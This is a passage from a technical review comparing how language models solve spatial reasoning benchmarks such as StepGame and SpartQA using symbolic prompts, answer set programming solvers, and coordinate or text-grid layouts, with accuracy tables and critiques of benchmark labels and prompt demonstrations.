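Later work has tried using symbols for a different part of the rationale. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, leave the facts in words and use symbols for the procedure. Their prompt numbers each sentence of the problem as a rule. Each step then names the rule it applies and the facts it applies it to, and the model adds the result to a running list of known facts, called KB for knowledge base. For a row of books, a step in this style might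 be:

```
=> F(KB(the red book is left of the green book), Rule2)
=> the red book is left of the blue book
# KB = {red left of green, red left of blue}
```

At the end, a line beginning with "Validate" checks the question against the list and gives the answer.

Only one of the four tests of Symbolic-Aided CoT is close to spatial reasoning. LogicalDeduction has 300 problems in which the model works out the order of three, five or seven objects from a list of clues. With Llama-3.1-8B, Symbolic-Aided CoT got 178 right, against 174 for ordinary CoT. With Qwen3-8B it got 232 against 218, and with Qwen3-14B 259 against 245. All three results favor Symbolic-Aided CoT, but each gain is at most about 1.6 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent samples. GPT-4 scored 86.3 percent with Symbolic-Aided CoT and 73.3 percent with CoT, but the CoT score comes from another team's experiment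 and the prompts may differ in other ways.

The larger gains are on tests of deduction with no spatial content. On ProofWriter, where the model decides whether a statement follows from facts and rules, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 57.8 to 78.7 percent. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the running list of facts helps keep the model from reasoning in circles. This benefit differs from the one Hu and colleagues claim for CoS, because the list adds to the steps.

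Wang, Cheng and colleagues do the opposite and turn symbols into words. In *Leveraging Language-based Representations for Better Solving Symbol-related Problems with Large Language Models*, they argue that models understand symbols, such as number sequences and chemical formulas, less well than ordinary language, and their method converts the symbols into words first. These symbols are part of the original problem, whereas in CoS the model can still refer back to a story in words. Even so, their work counts against the idea that models generally find symbols easier to understand.

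Nguyen and colleagues' weakest results are on FOLIO, a set of 204 problems that experts wrote about real-world subjects. Qwen3-14B dropped from 74.0 to 65.2 percent there, and the two 8B models each lost about a point. In a question about the tennis player Djokovic, the model used the outside fact that he is a famous athlete when reasoning in ordinary CoT, but used only the rules in the text when reasoning in symbols. Strict symbolic steps could cause similar trouble on ReSQ, where many answers depend on common sense, but neither Premsri and Kordjamshidi nor Rajpal and colleagues report a CoS score for it.

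## The case for logical form passed to a solver

All the prompts described so far leave the deduction to the model, whatever notation it writes in. Advocates of solvers want the model only to translate the story into formal facts and leave the deduction to a solver, because language models handle varied wording well and long chains of inference badly, while the reverse is true of ordinary programs.

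Yang and colleagues base this argument on GPT-3's ability to translate sentences into logical form. After a few examples, it turned "C is directly north east of D", "C is above D at 2 o'clock" and several other phrasings into the same fact, top_right(C, D). Li and colleagues also found, on StepGame, that the larger GPT models mapped single sentences to relations reliably but had trouble combining relations. Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, answered 77 percent of one-relation questions correctly but only 22 percent of ten-relation ones.

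### Answer set programming

Most of the solver systems that researchers have tried on StepGame use answer set programming (ASP). A person writes down facts and rules, and a general-purpose solver works out what follows, so nobody has to program the search. Rader and Russo (2025), in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, describe ASP as compact, readable and able to express common-sense reasoning. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, explain it with a standard example about birds:

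```
bird(tweety).
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
:- flies(X), penguin(X).
```

The first line is a fact. The middle line is a rule, in which ":-" means "if" and the capital X stands for any object. Under this rule, anything flies if it is a bird and the program cannot derive that it is a penguin. The last line is a constraint, which has no conclusion and rules out any solution in which a penguin flies.

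The solver looks for an answer set, a set of facts that the rules fully support and that breaks no constraint. Here the only answer set contains bird(tweety) and flies(tweety). Other programs can have several answer sets if the description leaves a choice open, or none if it contradicts itself.

Adding the fact penguin(tweety) removes the conclusion that Tweety flies. In ordinary first-order logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, which makes "usually" hard to express. ASP could handle the ReSQ question about the tourists, but someone would have to think of and write a rule that people visiting a school are inside it unless the text puts them elsewhere.

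### The worked story as a program

The story about Q, R, S and T takes only a few lines. Object names are in lower case because ASP treats capitalized names as variables.

```
rel(r, right, q).     rel(s, above, r).     rel(t, left, s).
offset(right, 1, 0).  offset(above, 0, 1).  offset(left, -1, 0).
at(q, 0, 0).
at(A, X+DX, Y+DY) :- at(B, X, Y), rel(A, D, B), offset(D, DX, DY).
```

The last line adapts the main rule in Yang and colleagues' program. Under this rule, if B is at (X, Y) and A lies in direction D from B, A's position is B's plus the offset for D. The solver applies the rule until it yields nothing new, which puts R at (1, 0), S at (1, 1) and T at (0, 1) through the same additions as in the coordinate notation. One more rule translates T's position into "above" by finding the direction whose offset has the same signs.

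The order of the sentences makes no difference, and distracting sentences only add positions that the question doesn't use. A longer chain makes the solver apply the rule more often, but each application is exact. If the story states a link in reverse, as in "Q is to the left of R", the program needs an extra rule to reverse it before it can step from Q to R.

### Why reversing and chaining are not enough

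Many spatial reasoners work without coordinates. They use a converse rule, which turns Right(R, Q) into Left(Q, R), and a transitivity rule, which combines two facts that have the same relation and share a middle object. For example, if A is left of B and B is left of C, then A is left of C.

These rules cannot link T to Q in the worked story. The story supplies three facts, Right(R, Q), Above(S, R) and Left(T, S), and the converse rule adds Left(Q, R), Below(R, S) and Right(S, T). Transitivity needs a pair such as Right(R, Q) and Right(Q, X), but no two of the six facts form such a pair, so the reasoner stops.

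Stopping is right if the relation words allow an offset along the other axis, the loosest reading discussed earlier. With Q at (0, 0), R at (1, −5), S at (1, −4) and T at (0, −4), all three sentences are true but T is below Q. *The Predictive Power of Spatial Relational Reasoning Models* describes SpatialReasoner, a program that implements a psychological theory of how people reason about space and looks for such alternative layouts to refute a conclusion.

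StepGame treats all steps as equal, which removes the rival layouts by replacing inequalities such as x_R > x_Q with equations such as x_R = x_Q + 1. A step to the right (+1) and a step to the left (−1) now cancel, whereas the inequalities x_R > x_Q and x_T < x_S don't determine how x_T compares with x_Q. The offsets in the program encode this convention. A person wrote them, and the solver would apply them even if they were wrong.

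### GPT-3 as the translator

Yang and colleagues had GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) translate most stories sentence by sentence, which usually worked better than translating a whole story at once. The prompt listed the direction for every clock position because GPT-3 could not work these out from examples alone. Clingo, an ASP solver, then derived the answers. The researchers tested the system on 1,000 noisy stories for each chain length. The table compares its accuracy in percent with that of SynSup, a neural network that Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi trained first on SpaRTUN and then on StepGame.

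| Relations in the chain | GPT-3 and solver | SynSup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| 3 | 89.1 | 92.0 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 79.1 |
| 5 | 92.9 | 70.3 |
| 6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| 7 | 91.2 | 58.7 |
| 8 | 90.4 | 52.1 |
| 9 | 89.0 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 88.3 | 45.7 |

The solver system's accuracy stays between 88 and 94 percent at every length, while SynSup's falls by more than half. Yang and colleagues attribute SynSup's early lead to wrong labels in the benchmark. SynSup had trained on stories with the same errors and learned to reproduce them, but a correct derivation is marked wrong where the label is wrong.

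A person can read the translated facts and trace each wrong answer to its cause. In the hand check of 1,000 questions, the system disagreed with the official answers on 108, and all but one of these disagreements came from wrong labels. The other came from GPT-3, which translated a sentence placing H between 2 and 3 on a clock face centred on E as right(H, E), where the label had upper right. Even this error is debatable, because the midpoint between 2 and 3 is only 15 degrees above the horizontal, closer to "right" than to the diagonal.

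On bAbI, the system scored 100 percent on the position and path-finding tasks, while CoT scored 70.8 and 28.7 percent. It did worse on CLUTRR, a set of stories about family relations with more natural sentences. Of 400 answers, 21 were wrong because GPT-3 misread the text. In one case, Watt and Celestine ask their mother whether they can play in the pool, and GPT-3 recorded a mother relation between Watt and Celestine.

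### Correcting StepGame

Li and colleagues traced the wrong labels to the 14 faulty sentence templates. All four faulty templates for "right" reverse the two objects. Another template places an object diagonally above itself. The generator used one sentence about a 45-degree angle for three different directions, so a reader cannot tell which one applies. Li and colleagues could not repair four of the templates in existing stories, so they removed the sentences that used them.

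The longer a story is, the more likely it is to contain a faulty sentence. In the noise-free test set, the share of questions whose story contains one rises from 7.6 percent for one relation to 54.3 percent for ten. In the noisy set it rises from 20.4 to 74.2 percent. The shares for ten relations are far higher than the 10.7 percent of labels that were wrong in Yang and colleagues' sample, because a faulty sentence often leaves the label correct. It may concern objects that the question doesn't depend on, or it may place an object three steps to the right instead of five, which is still "right".

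Li and colleagues then reran the solver method on corrected data, with 100 questions for each chain length. Davinci and the solver made two errors in 1,000 questions. Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, scored between 42 and 67 percent with the same solver because it mistranslated so many sentences. It did better on stories of four or more relations than on shorter ones, though accumulating errors should have had the opposite effect.

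They also replaced the language model with a program that looks up each sentence in the list of templates and reads off the relation. With the same solver, this program made no errors at any length.

The perfect score is better evidence about the benchmark than about the method. StepGame's generator picks a direction and then a template that expresses it. The matching program uses the same list of templates to recover the direction, and the solver uses the generator's own convention for offsets. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a new phrasing would need a new template and that the solver's rules are specific to the task. Still, the result shows that the answers to the corrected questions follow from the text, so a wrong answer to one of them is the model's error.

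Davinci's two errors are more informative, because it worked from a handful of examples without the list of templates. So few errors support the advocates' claim about translation, at least for short sentences that each state one relation. Curie's score shows that the method depends on accurate translation, since the solver could not correct the wrong facts it received.

### Stories that people wrote

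SpartQA-Human is a harder test for a solver, because its stories are in people's own words and do not fit a grid of equal steps. *Disentangling Extraction and Reasoning in Multi-hop Spatial Reasoning* (Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi, 2023) presents PistaQ, a system for such texts. Its extraction modules, which use the language model BERT, find the phrases for objects and relations and assign each relation a type. Another module works out which phrases refer to the same object. The extracted facts then go to a reasoner written in Prolog, a logic programming language.

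The reasoner has the converse and transitivity rules, as well as containment rules of the kind SpaRTUN tests. None of these rules requires steps of equal length.

Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi compared PistaQ with GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), given eight examples, and with a version of BERT given extra training on SpaRTUN. The F1 column covers questions that ask for every relation between two objects.

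| System | Yes/no questions right (of 143) | F1, find the relations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with extra training | 70 | 50.6 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 86 | 44.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CoT | 90 | 38.5 |
| PistaQ | 108 | 46.8 |
| PistaQ with hand-annotated facts | 114 | 75.2 |

PistaQ answered 18 more questions correctly than CoT, a lead of about 2.3 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent samples. This lead is larger than any gap between CoT and a symbolic prompt in Premsri and Kordjamshidi's experiment on the same benchmark. But the comparison favours PistaQ because its modules were trained on annotated text from SpartQA-Human, while GPT-3.5 saw only the examples in its prompt.

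Part of PistaQ's lead comes from how it handles words such as "all". In one story, block B contains five triangles and block A contains a blue one. The question is whether B has all the triangles. GPT-3.5 listed the five in B and answered yes. In a version of PistaQ that used GPT-3.5 Turbo for extraction, the reasoner checked every triangle in the story, found that the blue one was not in B and answered no.

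The scoring may also explain part of PistaQ's success on yes/no questions. The researchers counted "do not know" answers as "no", and PistaQ answers no whenever it has failed to extract a relation, so a system that extracted nothing would be right about half the time. This helps to explain why PistaQ did so well although its F1 score for identifying relation types was below 50, and why perfect facts would have let it answer only six more of these questions correctly. When a question asks for a list of relations, a missing fact lowers the score. On those questions PistaQ did worse than BERT, and hand-annotated facts raised its F1 score by 28 points.

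In the last row of the table, PistaQ used facts that people had annotated and still got 29 of the 143 yes/no questions wrong, about twice as many as a person would. Those errors must come from gaps in the rules, from mistakes in matching objects in the question to objects in the story, or from the annotations themselves.

On SpaRTUN, which uses program-generated text, PistaQ scored 96.4 percent on yes/no questions and 94.5 percent on the others, while BERT scored 91.8 percent on both. PistaQ's reasoner comes from the same 2022 paper as SpaRTUN, so it is unsurprising, as with StepGame, that the rules fit the labels closely. PistaQ scored only 47.2 percent on ReSQ, where many answers depend on common sense that its rules don't cover.

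### Letting the model write the program

The most common objection to solvers is that they need hand-written rules. Premsri and Kordjamshidi argue that knowledge written by people often fails to cover every scenario. Yang and colleagues list the need for such rules among their own system's limitations, but reply that a small amount of knowledge can be useful across many tasks. They used the same module of spatial rules for bAbI, StepGame and gSCAN, a benchmark in which an agent follows commands on a grid.

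Newer systems have the model write more than facts and use the solver to catch its mistakes. *Dspy-based Neural-Symbolic Pipeline to Enhance Spatial Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Sun and Kuhn, 2024) describes one built with DSPy, a library for combining several calls to a language model into one program. The model translates the problem into ASP, the solver runs the result, and the model uses the solver's feedback to try again. The feedback is useful because a solver rejects a program with a syntax error and returns no answer set for one that contradicts itself.

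On StepGame, the pipeline scored 87.7, 75.6 and 80.8 percent with three different language models, compared with about 30 percent when the models answered directly. On SpartQA it scored 67.2, 69.4 and 70.3 percent. The paper's conclusion gives 92 and 65 percent, which do not match its tables, so the table figures are safer to use. Yang and colleagues scored higher than all three StepGame results with an older model and handwritten rules, even though about a tenth of their labels were wrong.

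Ishay and Lee, who worked on that earlier system, have since dropped the hand-written rules. Their model receives the problem, general instructions and a short guide to ASP, and writes the whole program. After each run it sees the solver's output and either revises the program or accepts the answer. Across six benchmarks and five models, average accuracy was 51.3 percent without the solver and 78.0 percent with it. On their largest logic grid puzzles, it was 24.2 percent without the solver and 71.3 percent with it.

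None of the six benchmarks tests whether a model can read a spatial description. The puzzles are hard because there are many combinations to search, and a solver helps most with that kind of search. On BoardgameQA, where the text states which rules take priority, average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 82.4 percent with the solver.

Feedback from a solver also does little to correct a misreading that produces a valid program. Suppose a model translates "T is to the left of S" as rel(t, right, s). The program runs without an error message, puts T at (2, 1) and returns "upper right". None of its rules or constraints conflict with the wrong fact, so the mistake remains unless the model rereads the story and notices it.

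## The case for coordinates and grids

A solver can handle long chains because it assigns every object a position and stores it. Advocates of layouts think a language model would also benefit from such a record. In their view, intermediate steps help when they record where things are, and the choice of words, symbols or numbers matters less.

They argue that coordinates give a model less to keep track of. After six steps in words, the model has either six directions to combine or a summary such as "upper right" that omits the distances. With coordinates, it has one pair of numbers, and the seventh step needs only that pair and the next relation. Late steps should therefore be no harder than early ones.

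### Adding up the offsets

Li and colleagues wrote a CoT prompt for StepGame that makes the model keep a running position. At each step, the model finds an unused sentence that mentions the current object, names the relation in plain terms, and adds the relation's offset to the current object's position to get the next object's.

One of their demonstrations asks where W is relative to E and starts with W at (0, 0).

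| Link found in the story | Relation named | Offset added |
|---|---|---|
| W is to the right of and below M | M is to the upper left of W | M = (0, 0) + (−1, 1) = (−1, 1) |
| Q is at the top left, M at the bottom right | Q is to the upper left of M | Q = (−1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (−2, 2) |
| Q is to the right of O | O is to the left of Q | O = (−2, 2) + (−1, 0) = (−3, 2) |
| O is to the upper right of E | E is to the lower left of O | E = (−3, 2) + (−1, −1) = (−4, 1) |

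W is four columns to the right of E and one row below it, so the answer is "lower right". Because the chain starts from the object in question, the model has to reverse three of the four sentences.

For the same question, the demonstration in Yang and colleagues' earlier CoT prompt lists the four relations between W and E in order and then gives the answer, so the model has to combine them in one step without writing it out. That may be why the prompt lost its advantage on longer chains.

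Li and colleagues' prompt also specifies that objects sit on equally spaced grid points and lists the offset for each relation. Their plain prompt, which has no steps, includes neither detail. Some of the improvement could therefore come from knowing StepGame's convention rather than from writing coordinates.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on noise-free stories of three to ten relations from the corrected benchmark. The method in the last column adds a search for the right chain of links before the coordinate steps.

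| Model | No steps | Coordinate CoT | Search, then coordinate CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.5 | 79.4 | 90.0 |
| Davinci | 24.0 | 43.9 | 53.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.9 | 29.8 | 33.8 |

Coordinate CoT nearly doubled Davinci's accuracy on 800 questions, a gain of more than eight standard errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained three points, which could be due to chance. Li and colleagues suspect that their long prompt, with its coordinates and relations, was too demanding for that model.

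### Searching for the chain of links

A model that picks the wrong link can reach a dead end and conclude that the story doesn't contain the answer. To prevent this, Li and colleagues adapted Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model proposes several next steps and rates them before continuing.

In one of their examples, the model has to find a chain from G to Q in a story with ten relations. It first lists the relations as pairs, such as G-N and G-A, without their directions. G is linked only to N and A, so the model proposes extending the chain to either one. It then rates each chain's chance of reaching Q as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". The chain to N is impossible because N has no unused links, but the one to A continues through T, Y and L to Q. The system keeps the three best-rated chains at each step and stops when one reaches the target. The model uses the directions only after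 this search, when it adds up the offsets.

The objects in a noise-free StepGame story form a single chain, so the only choice is which way to go from the first object. A short conventional program could find the right direction by trying both.

GPT-4 built the chains for all three models, so Davinci and GPT-3.5 Turbo only had to name the relations and add the offsets. Davinci still got almost half of the answers wrong, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got two thirds wrong. Finding the chain was therefore not the main difficulty for these two models.

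On 20 questions about stories with ten relations, GPT-4 got 5 right without steps (25 percent), 13 with coordinate CoT (65 percent) and 19 with the search (95 percent). With so few questions, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 9 to 49 percent, 41 to 85 percent and 75 to almost 100 percent. The order of the three methods is probably right, since it also holds in the averages for three to ten relations, but the size of the gaps at ten relations is very uncertain.

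These scores also don't mean that GPT-4 can reliably combine ten relations, because many of the questions need fewer, as Cohn and Blackwell note in *QSTRBench* (2026). In the example, G and Q are only five links apart.

### Letting a program place the objects

Rajpal and colleagues use a program to do the adding. The language model turns the story into relational triples, one sentence at a time. A Python program then places the objects in a text grid, or a Prolog solver finds coordinates that satisfy all the triples. If the triples contradict one another, the solver finds no coordinates. The model then answers the question from the layout, without seeing the story. For the pruned versions, the model picks which objects to keep.

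One of their stories has five relations. P is to the lower right of V, E is above V, X is to the lower left of P, Y is to the upper left of C, and Y is to the right of X. The question is where E is relative to Y. Working from the text, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered "above", which misses the horizontal part. The program used that model's own triples to build this grid:

```
        Col 1  Col 2  Col 3
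Row 1   E      -      -
Row 2   V      -      -
Row 3   -      P      -
Row 4   X      Y      -
Row 5   -      -      C
```

E is in a higher row than Y and one column further left, and with the grid the model correctly answered "upper left".

The next table shows percent accuracy on StepGame by the number of relations in the story. Each figure comes from 500 questions, or 125 for GPT-5.1. The coordinates and grids are the pruned versions.

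| Relations | Llama-3.1-70B, text | Llama-3.1-70B, coordinates | Llama-3.1-70B, grid | Qwen3-32B, text | Qwen3-32B, coordinates | Qwen3-32B, grid | GPT-5.1, text | GPT-5.1, coordinates | GPT-5.1, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 87 | 92 | 94 | 86 | 92 | 99 | 94 | 92 |
| 2 | 62 | 85 | 92 | 78 | 84 | 90 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 3 | 50 | 84 | 88 | 72 | 83 | 87 | 85 | 87 | 88 |
| 4 | 45 | 85 | 87 | 70 | 81 | 84 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
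| 5 | 36 | 86 | 87 | 65 | 84 | 86 | 79 | 88 | 86 |
| 6 | 37 | 80 | 83 | 62 | 80 | 82 | 71 | 89 | 88 |
| 7 | 32 | 81 | 88 | 63 | 82 | 84 | 62 | 90 | 92 |
| 8 | 34 | 80 | 84 | 61 | 81 | 80 | 61 | 80 | 85 |
| 9 | 30 | 78 | 83 | 54 | 77 | 78 | 50 | 87 | 89 |
| 10 | 27 | 77 | 82 | 50 | 78 | 78 | 58 | 79 | 84 |
| Average | 44.7 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 67.0 | 81.6 | 84.1 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

With five or more relations, both layouts beat text for every model. With ten, the grid leads by 26 to 55 points. The gain of "up to 42%" in the paper's abstract is Llama's average improvement, from 44.7 to 86.7 percent.

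The program combines the relations in these tests, so the gains don't show that a grid helps models combine relations. A model given the grid only has to compare two rows and two columns, however long the story was. In this respect the system is closer to a solver than to CoT.

It is not especially accurate for a solver system. Davinci, a much older model, made only two errors in 1,000 when Li and colleagues paired it with an answer set solver on corrected stories. The translation prompts differ between the two studies, and the stories may too, but the gap shows how much accuracy depends on the translation. When Rajpal and colleagues supplied error-free triples, Qwen3-32B scored 100 percent with the full grid.

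Llama-3.1-70B scored 88.9 percent with the full grid in that test and 97.2 percent with the pruned one, so it sometimes misread a correct but crowded grid. When the models extracted the triples themselves, pruning raised Llama's average by ten points but changed the other two models' averages by less than a point. Models can misread small grids too. In one case, Qwen3-8B had a correct grid with only two objects and reversed their rows. A program that places the objects could also compare their rows, which would avoid this mistake.

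The grid lowers accuracy on the easiest questions, those with one relation. GPT-5.1 answered 99 percent of them correctly from the text but 92 percent with a grid. A single sentence in the text contains the answer to such a question, so translating that sentence into a triple and then a grid only adds chances for error.

Rajpal and colleagues also reran Li and colleagues' tree search, which allows a direct comparison between having the model calculate positions and having a program do it. GPT-5.1 averaged 86.0 percent with the search, close to its 88.1 percent with the grid. It did better with the search on stories of up to six relations and better with the grid on longer ones. With ten relations, it scored 70 percent with the search and 84 percent with the grid. Llama averaged 78.8 percent with the search, 34 points more than from the text. Qwen3-32B, which already reasoned at length before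 answering, gained only one point from the search but 17 from the grid.

GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning effort set to "none", so its text scores are not the best it could do. The study doesn't show whether a grid would still help if the model reasoned first.

ReSQ's descriptions are too loose for the Python program's templates, so a language model has to draw the grids. When GPT-5.1 drew them, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 80.3 to 85.2 percent. When Qwen drew its own, it scored 79.8 percent at best. Llama's accuracy rose from 77.0 to 80.3 percent with GPT-5.1's grids and to 78.2 percent with its own. Much of the benefit on ReSQ may therefore come from having a stronger model read the description.

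### Switching between text and grid

Text and grid reasoning fail on different questions. In a sample of 250 StepGame questions, GPT-5.1 got 51 right only with the grid and 20 right only with text. Rajpal and colleagues therefore built a rule that keeps the text answer when it looks reliable and the question looks easy, and otherwise uses the grid.

The rule measures reliability with a trust score,

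T = 0.6F + 0.4P.

F, or faithfulness, is the average of two checks on the sentences the model cites to support its answer. The model earns one point if it gives the same answer from those sentences alone, and another if it answers "don't know" once they are removed. P, or plausibility, is the average of two other checks. One measures how often the answer stays the same across three rewordings of the cited sentences, and the other tests whether the model gives the opposite answer when the question is reversed.

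A separate complexity score, C, runs from 0 to 1. For StepGame it combines chain length, the number of supporting sentences, the share of irrelevant sentences, the difficulty of the wording and the share of diagonal relations. The chain length comes from the problem rather than the model's answer, and it would not be supplied with a text outside a benchmark.

The system keeps the text answer only if T reaches one threshold and C is below another. The researchers tuned both thresholds for each model and benchmark. For GPT-5.1 on StepGame, they are 0.75 for T and 0.40 for C. If the model repeats its answer from the cited sentences but still answers without them, F is 0.5 and T can't exceed 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. That is below the threshold, so the system switches to the grid without calculating P or C.

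The next table shows the results on 1,000 StepGame questions, or 500 for GPT-5.1. "Perfect choice" is the score of a system that picks the correct answer whenever either route finds it.

| Model | Text | Grid | Switching | Perfect choice | Tokens per question, grid | Tokens per question, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.4 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 15,472 | 15,928 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 91.2 | 19,218 | 19,137 |
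| GPT-5.1 | 71.2 | 83.6 | 85.2 | 91.6 | 15,727 | 17,399 |

Switching answered only four to eight more questions correctly per model than always using the grid, which is within the range of chance. It saved almost no tokens because it still used the grid for 70 to 80 percent of questions, and the checks took about 4,000 to 6,400 tokens per question. Answering from the text took about 250 tokens for Llama and GPT-5.1 and 2,000 for Qwen. On SpaRTUN, switching used 6 to 12 percent fewer tokens than always using the grid, and accuracy was the same or up to 0.9 points higher.

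A simpler rule based on story length would not do much better. Using whichever of text and pruned grid scored higher at each length would have raised GPT-5.1's average in the main test from 88.1 to 88.9 percent. Getting close to a perfect choice would require detecting which individual answers are wrong.

### Grids that the model draws itself

A model can also draw the layout without help from a program. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Mind's Eye of LLMs*, tested a one-line prompt with no demonstrations: "Visualize the state after each reasoning step." In this method, which they call Visualization-of-Thought (VoT), the model writes a step, draws the resulting situation as a small grid of text characters, and continues from there.

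The experiments compared VoT with two other prompts. One told the model to think step by step, and the other also told it not to draw. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| Task | CoT | CoT without drawing | VoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the object at the end of a walk through a 3 × 3 map described in words | 54.0 | 35.5 | 59.0 |
| Plan a whole route on a text map | 9.5 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
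| Choose the next step of a route | 48.6 | 48.5 | 55.3 |
| Choose the piece that fits a gap in a tiled rectangle | 54.2 | 47.0 | 63.9 |

Only the map task resembles the benchmarks discussed so far, because the other tasks supply a grid in the question. On the map task, VoT's lead over CoT is 10 questions out of 200, about one standard error. The prompt that forbade drawing did much worse. GPT-4 sometimes drew grids without being asked, so the CoT score already includes some of the benefit of drawing.

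Wu and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the final grids in the route and tiling tasks were accurate. When the final grid was accurate, GPT-4 answered correctly 65 percent of the time on routes and 77 percent on tiling. Smaller models benefited less reliably from drawing grids. On the map task, Llama-3-70B rose from 26.0 to 32.5 percent, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B changed by a percentage point or less.

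When the map was a ring of 12 places, VoT did slightly worse than CoT, with 49.5 percent against 52.5. GPT-4 could solve that task with arithmetic. For example, 15 steps clockwise and 3 back is 12 steps, a full circle. A single number gives the position on a ring, so a drawing adds work but little information.

*The Power of Bullet Lists* (Cho, Park and Hockenmaier, 2025) adds two instructions to VoT. The first tells the model to rewrite the description as a bullet list. The second tells it to solve the problem twice, once with coordinates and once with drawings, and to use the second attempt to correct the first. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the bullet list cut the share of wrong starting grids from 52 to 8 percent. On the map task, GPT-4o scored 26.2 percent with plain VoT and 83.8 percent with the full method.

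Most of that improvement remained without the drawings. With the bullet list, GPT-4o scored 48.8 percent with grids alone and 80.5 percent with coordinates alone. Using both added 3.3 points, about one standard error. Without the list, the model scored only 31.3 percent using both, so it also needed a clean list of facts to work from. Premsri and Kordjamshidi saw a similar but much smaller effect when they split SpartQA stories into single statements.

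*Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models can draw useful grids. The researchers generated scenes with up to eight objects and twelve relations, each with a description, a correct grid and a question. The test set has 1,000 examples. Each model answered once from the description alone, once after drawing its own grid, and once when given the correct grid with the description.

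| Model | Description only | Draws a grid first | Correct grid supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.7 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.7 | 66.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 66.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.8 | 82.3 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8 | 83.8 | 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.3 | 91.9 | 97.0 |

All six models were less accurate when they drew a grid first and more accurate when they were given a correct one. Models are better at reading grids than at making them. GPT-4.1 scored 72.5 percent at describing a grid in words and 53.6 percent at drawing one from a description. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a model can read a grid one part at a time, but to draw one it has to place all the objects so that every relation holds at once.

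The results suggest that a correct layout helps, but they are evidence against asking an untrained model to draw one. A running list of coordinates may be easier to produce, because each new position depends only on the one before it, but Huang and colleagues did not test coordinates.

They also trained Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples of turning descriptions into grids. Its accuracy when answering from the description alone, without drawing a grid, rose from 75.0 to 82.2 percent. The trained model still did worse, at 79.1 percent, when it drew a grid first. Training it only to describe grids in words left it at 73.7 percent. The gains from drawing practice carried over to StepGame, SpartQA and a bAbI route-finding task, none of which contains grids.

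## Does the notation matter, or what the steps contain?

Huang and colleagues' models gained accuracy from correct grids and lost accuracy with their own, although the two kinds of grid used the same notation and differed only in content. Most comparisons between notations change both the form of a step and what the step works out. "T is to the left of S" and T < S are the same step in two notations. T < S and T = (0, 1) also differ in content, because the pair of numbers records T's position relative to the starting object.

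### The Brick World demonstrations side by side

Brick World provides the best evidence for symbols, so it matters whether its two prompts differ only in notation. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Symbol Prompting for Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a later version of their paper, say that they wrote the CoS demonstrations for the same examples as the CoT ones. However, the two sets of 1D demonstrations in their appendix have no problems in common, though each has five problems with 24 bricks in total.

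Both sets do include a stack of five bricks with brick D as the target, which makes a close comparison possible.

| | CoS | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| True stack, top to bottom | A, E, D, B, C | E, A, C, B, D |
| What the rationale gives first | Single links: A//E, E//D, D//B | The whole stack, bottom to top: B, D, C, A, E |
| What it gives next | The whole stack, top to bottom: A//E//D//B//C | Single removals: E off A, A off C, C off B, B off D |
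| Answer | A, E, D | E, A, C, B, D |

The two rationales contain much the same information, since each removal in the CoT version names a link between two bricks, but they give it in opposite orders. A model that imitates the CoS version finds one link at a time and then joins them. With the CoT version, it has to write down the whole stack before any of the links, so the hardest step comes first, with no earlier steps to work from. In the CoS version the model can also copy the answer from the left end of the string, while the CoT list runs the other way.

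This could explain why CoS had its largest 1D lead in the one setting without a shortcut, where both the letters and the sentences were out of order.

Some of the demonstrations also contain mistakes.

| Demonstration | Bricks | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| CoS 1 | 3 | None |
| CoS 2 | 3 | None |
| CoS 3 | 5 | Leaves one link (B//C) out of the list, but includes it in the joined string |
| CoS 4 | 6 | None |
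| CoS 5 | 7 | Uses // for "is under" instead of "is on top of", and gives the whole stack before the links |
| CoT 1 | 5 | Swaps the two lowest bricks in the stack, but gives the right answer |
| CoT 2 | 3 | Gives a wrong answer |
| CoT 3 | 8 | None |
| CoT 4 | 5 | None, though only the answer mentions taking D |
| CoT 5 | 3 | None |

The worst mistake is in the second CoT demonstration. Brick B is on C, C is on A, and the question is how to get B. Nothing is on top of B, so the answer is just B. The demonstration describes the stack correctly, but then removes C and A from under B and answers C, A, B. In the first CoT demonstration, the removals contradict the stack the rationale has just described.

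The CoS prompts also contain errors. One navigation demonstration gives a 600-metre route from store E to school J, through a bank and a garden, although the story has a 500-metre route. The mistake does not change the answer, because another school is 200 metres from the start.

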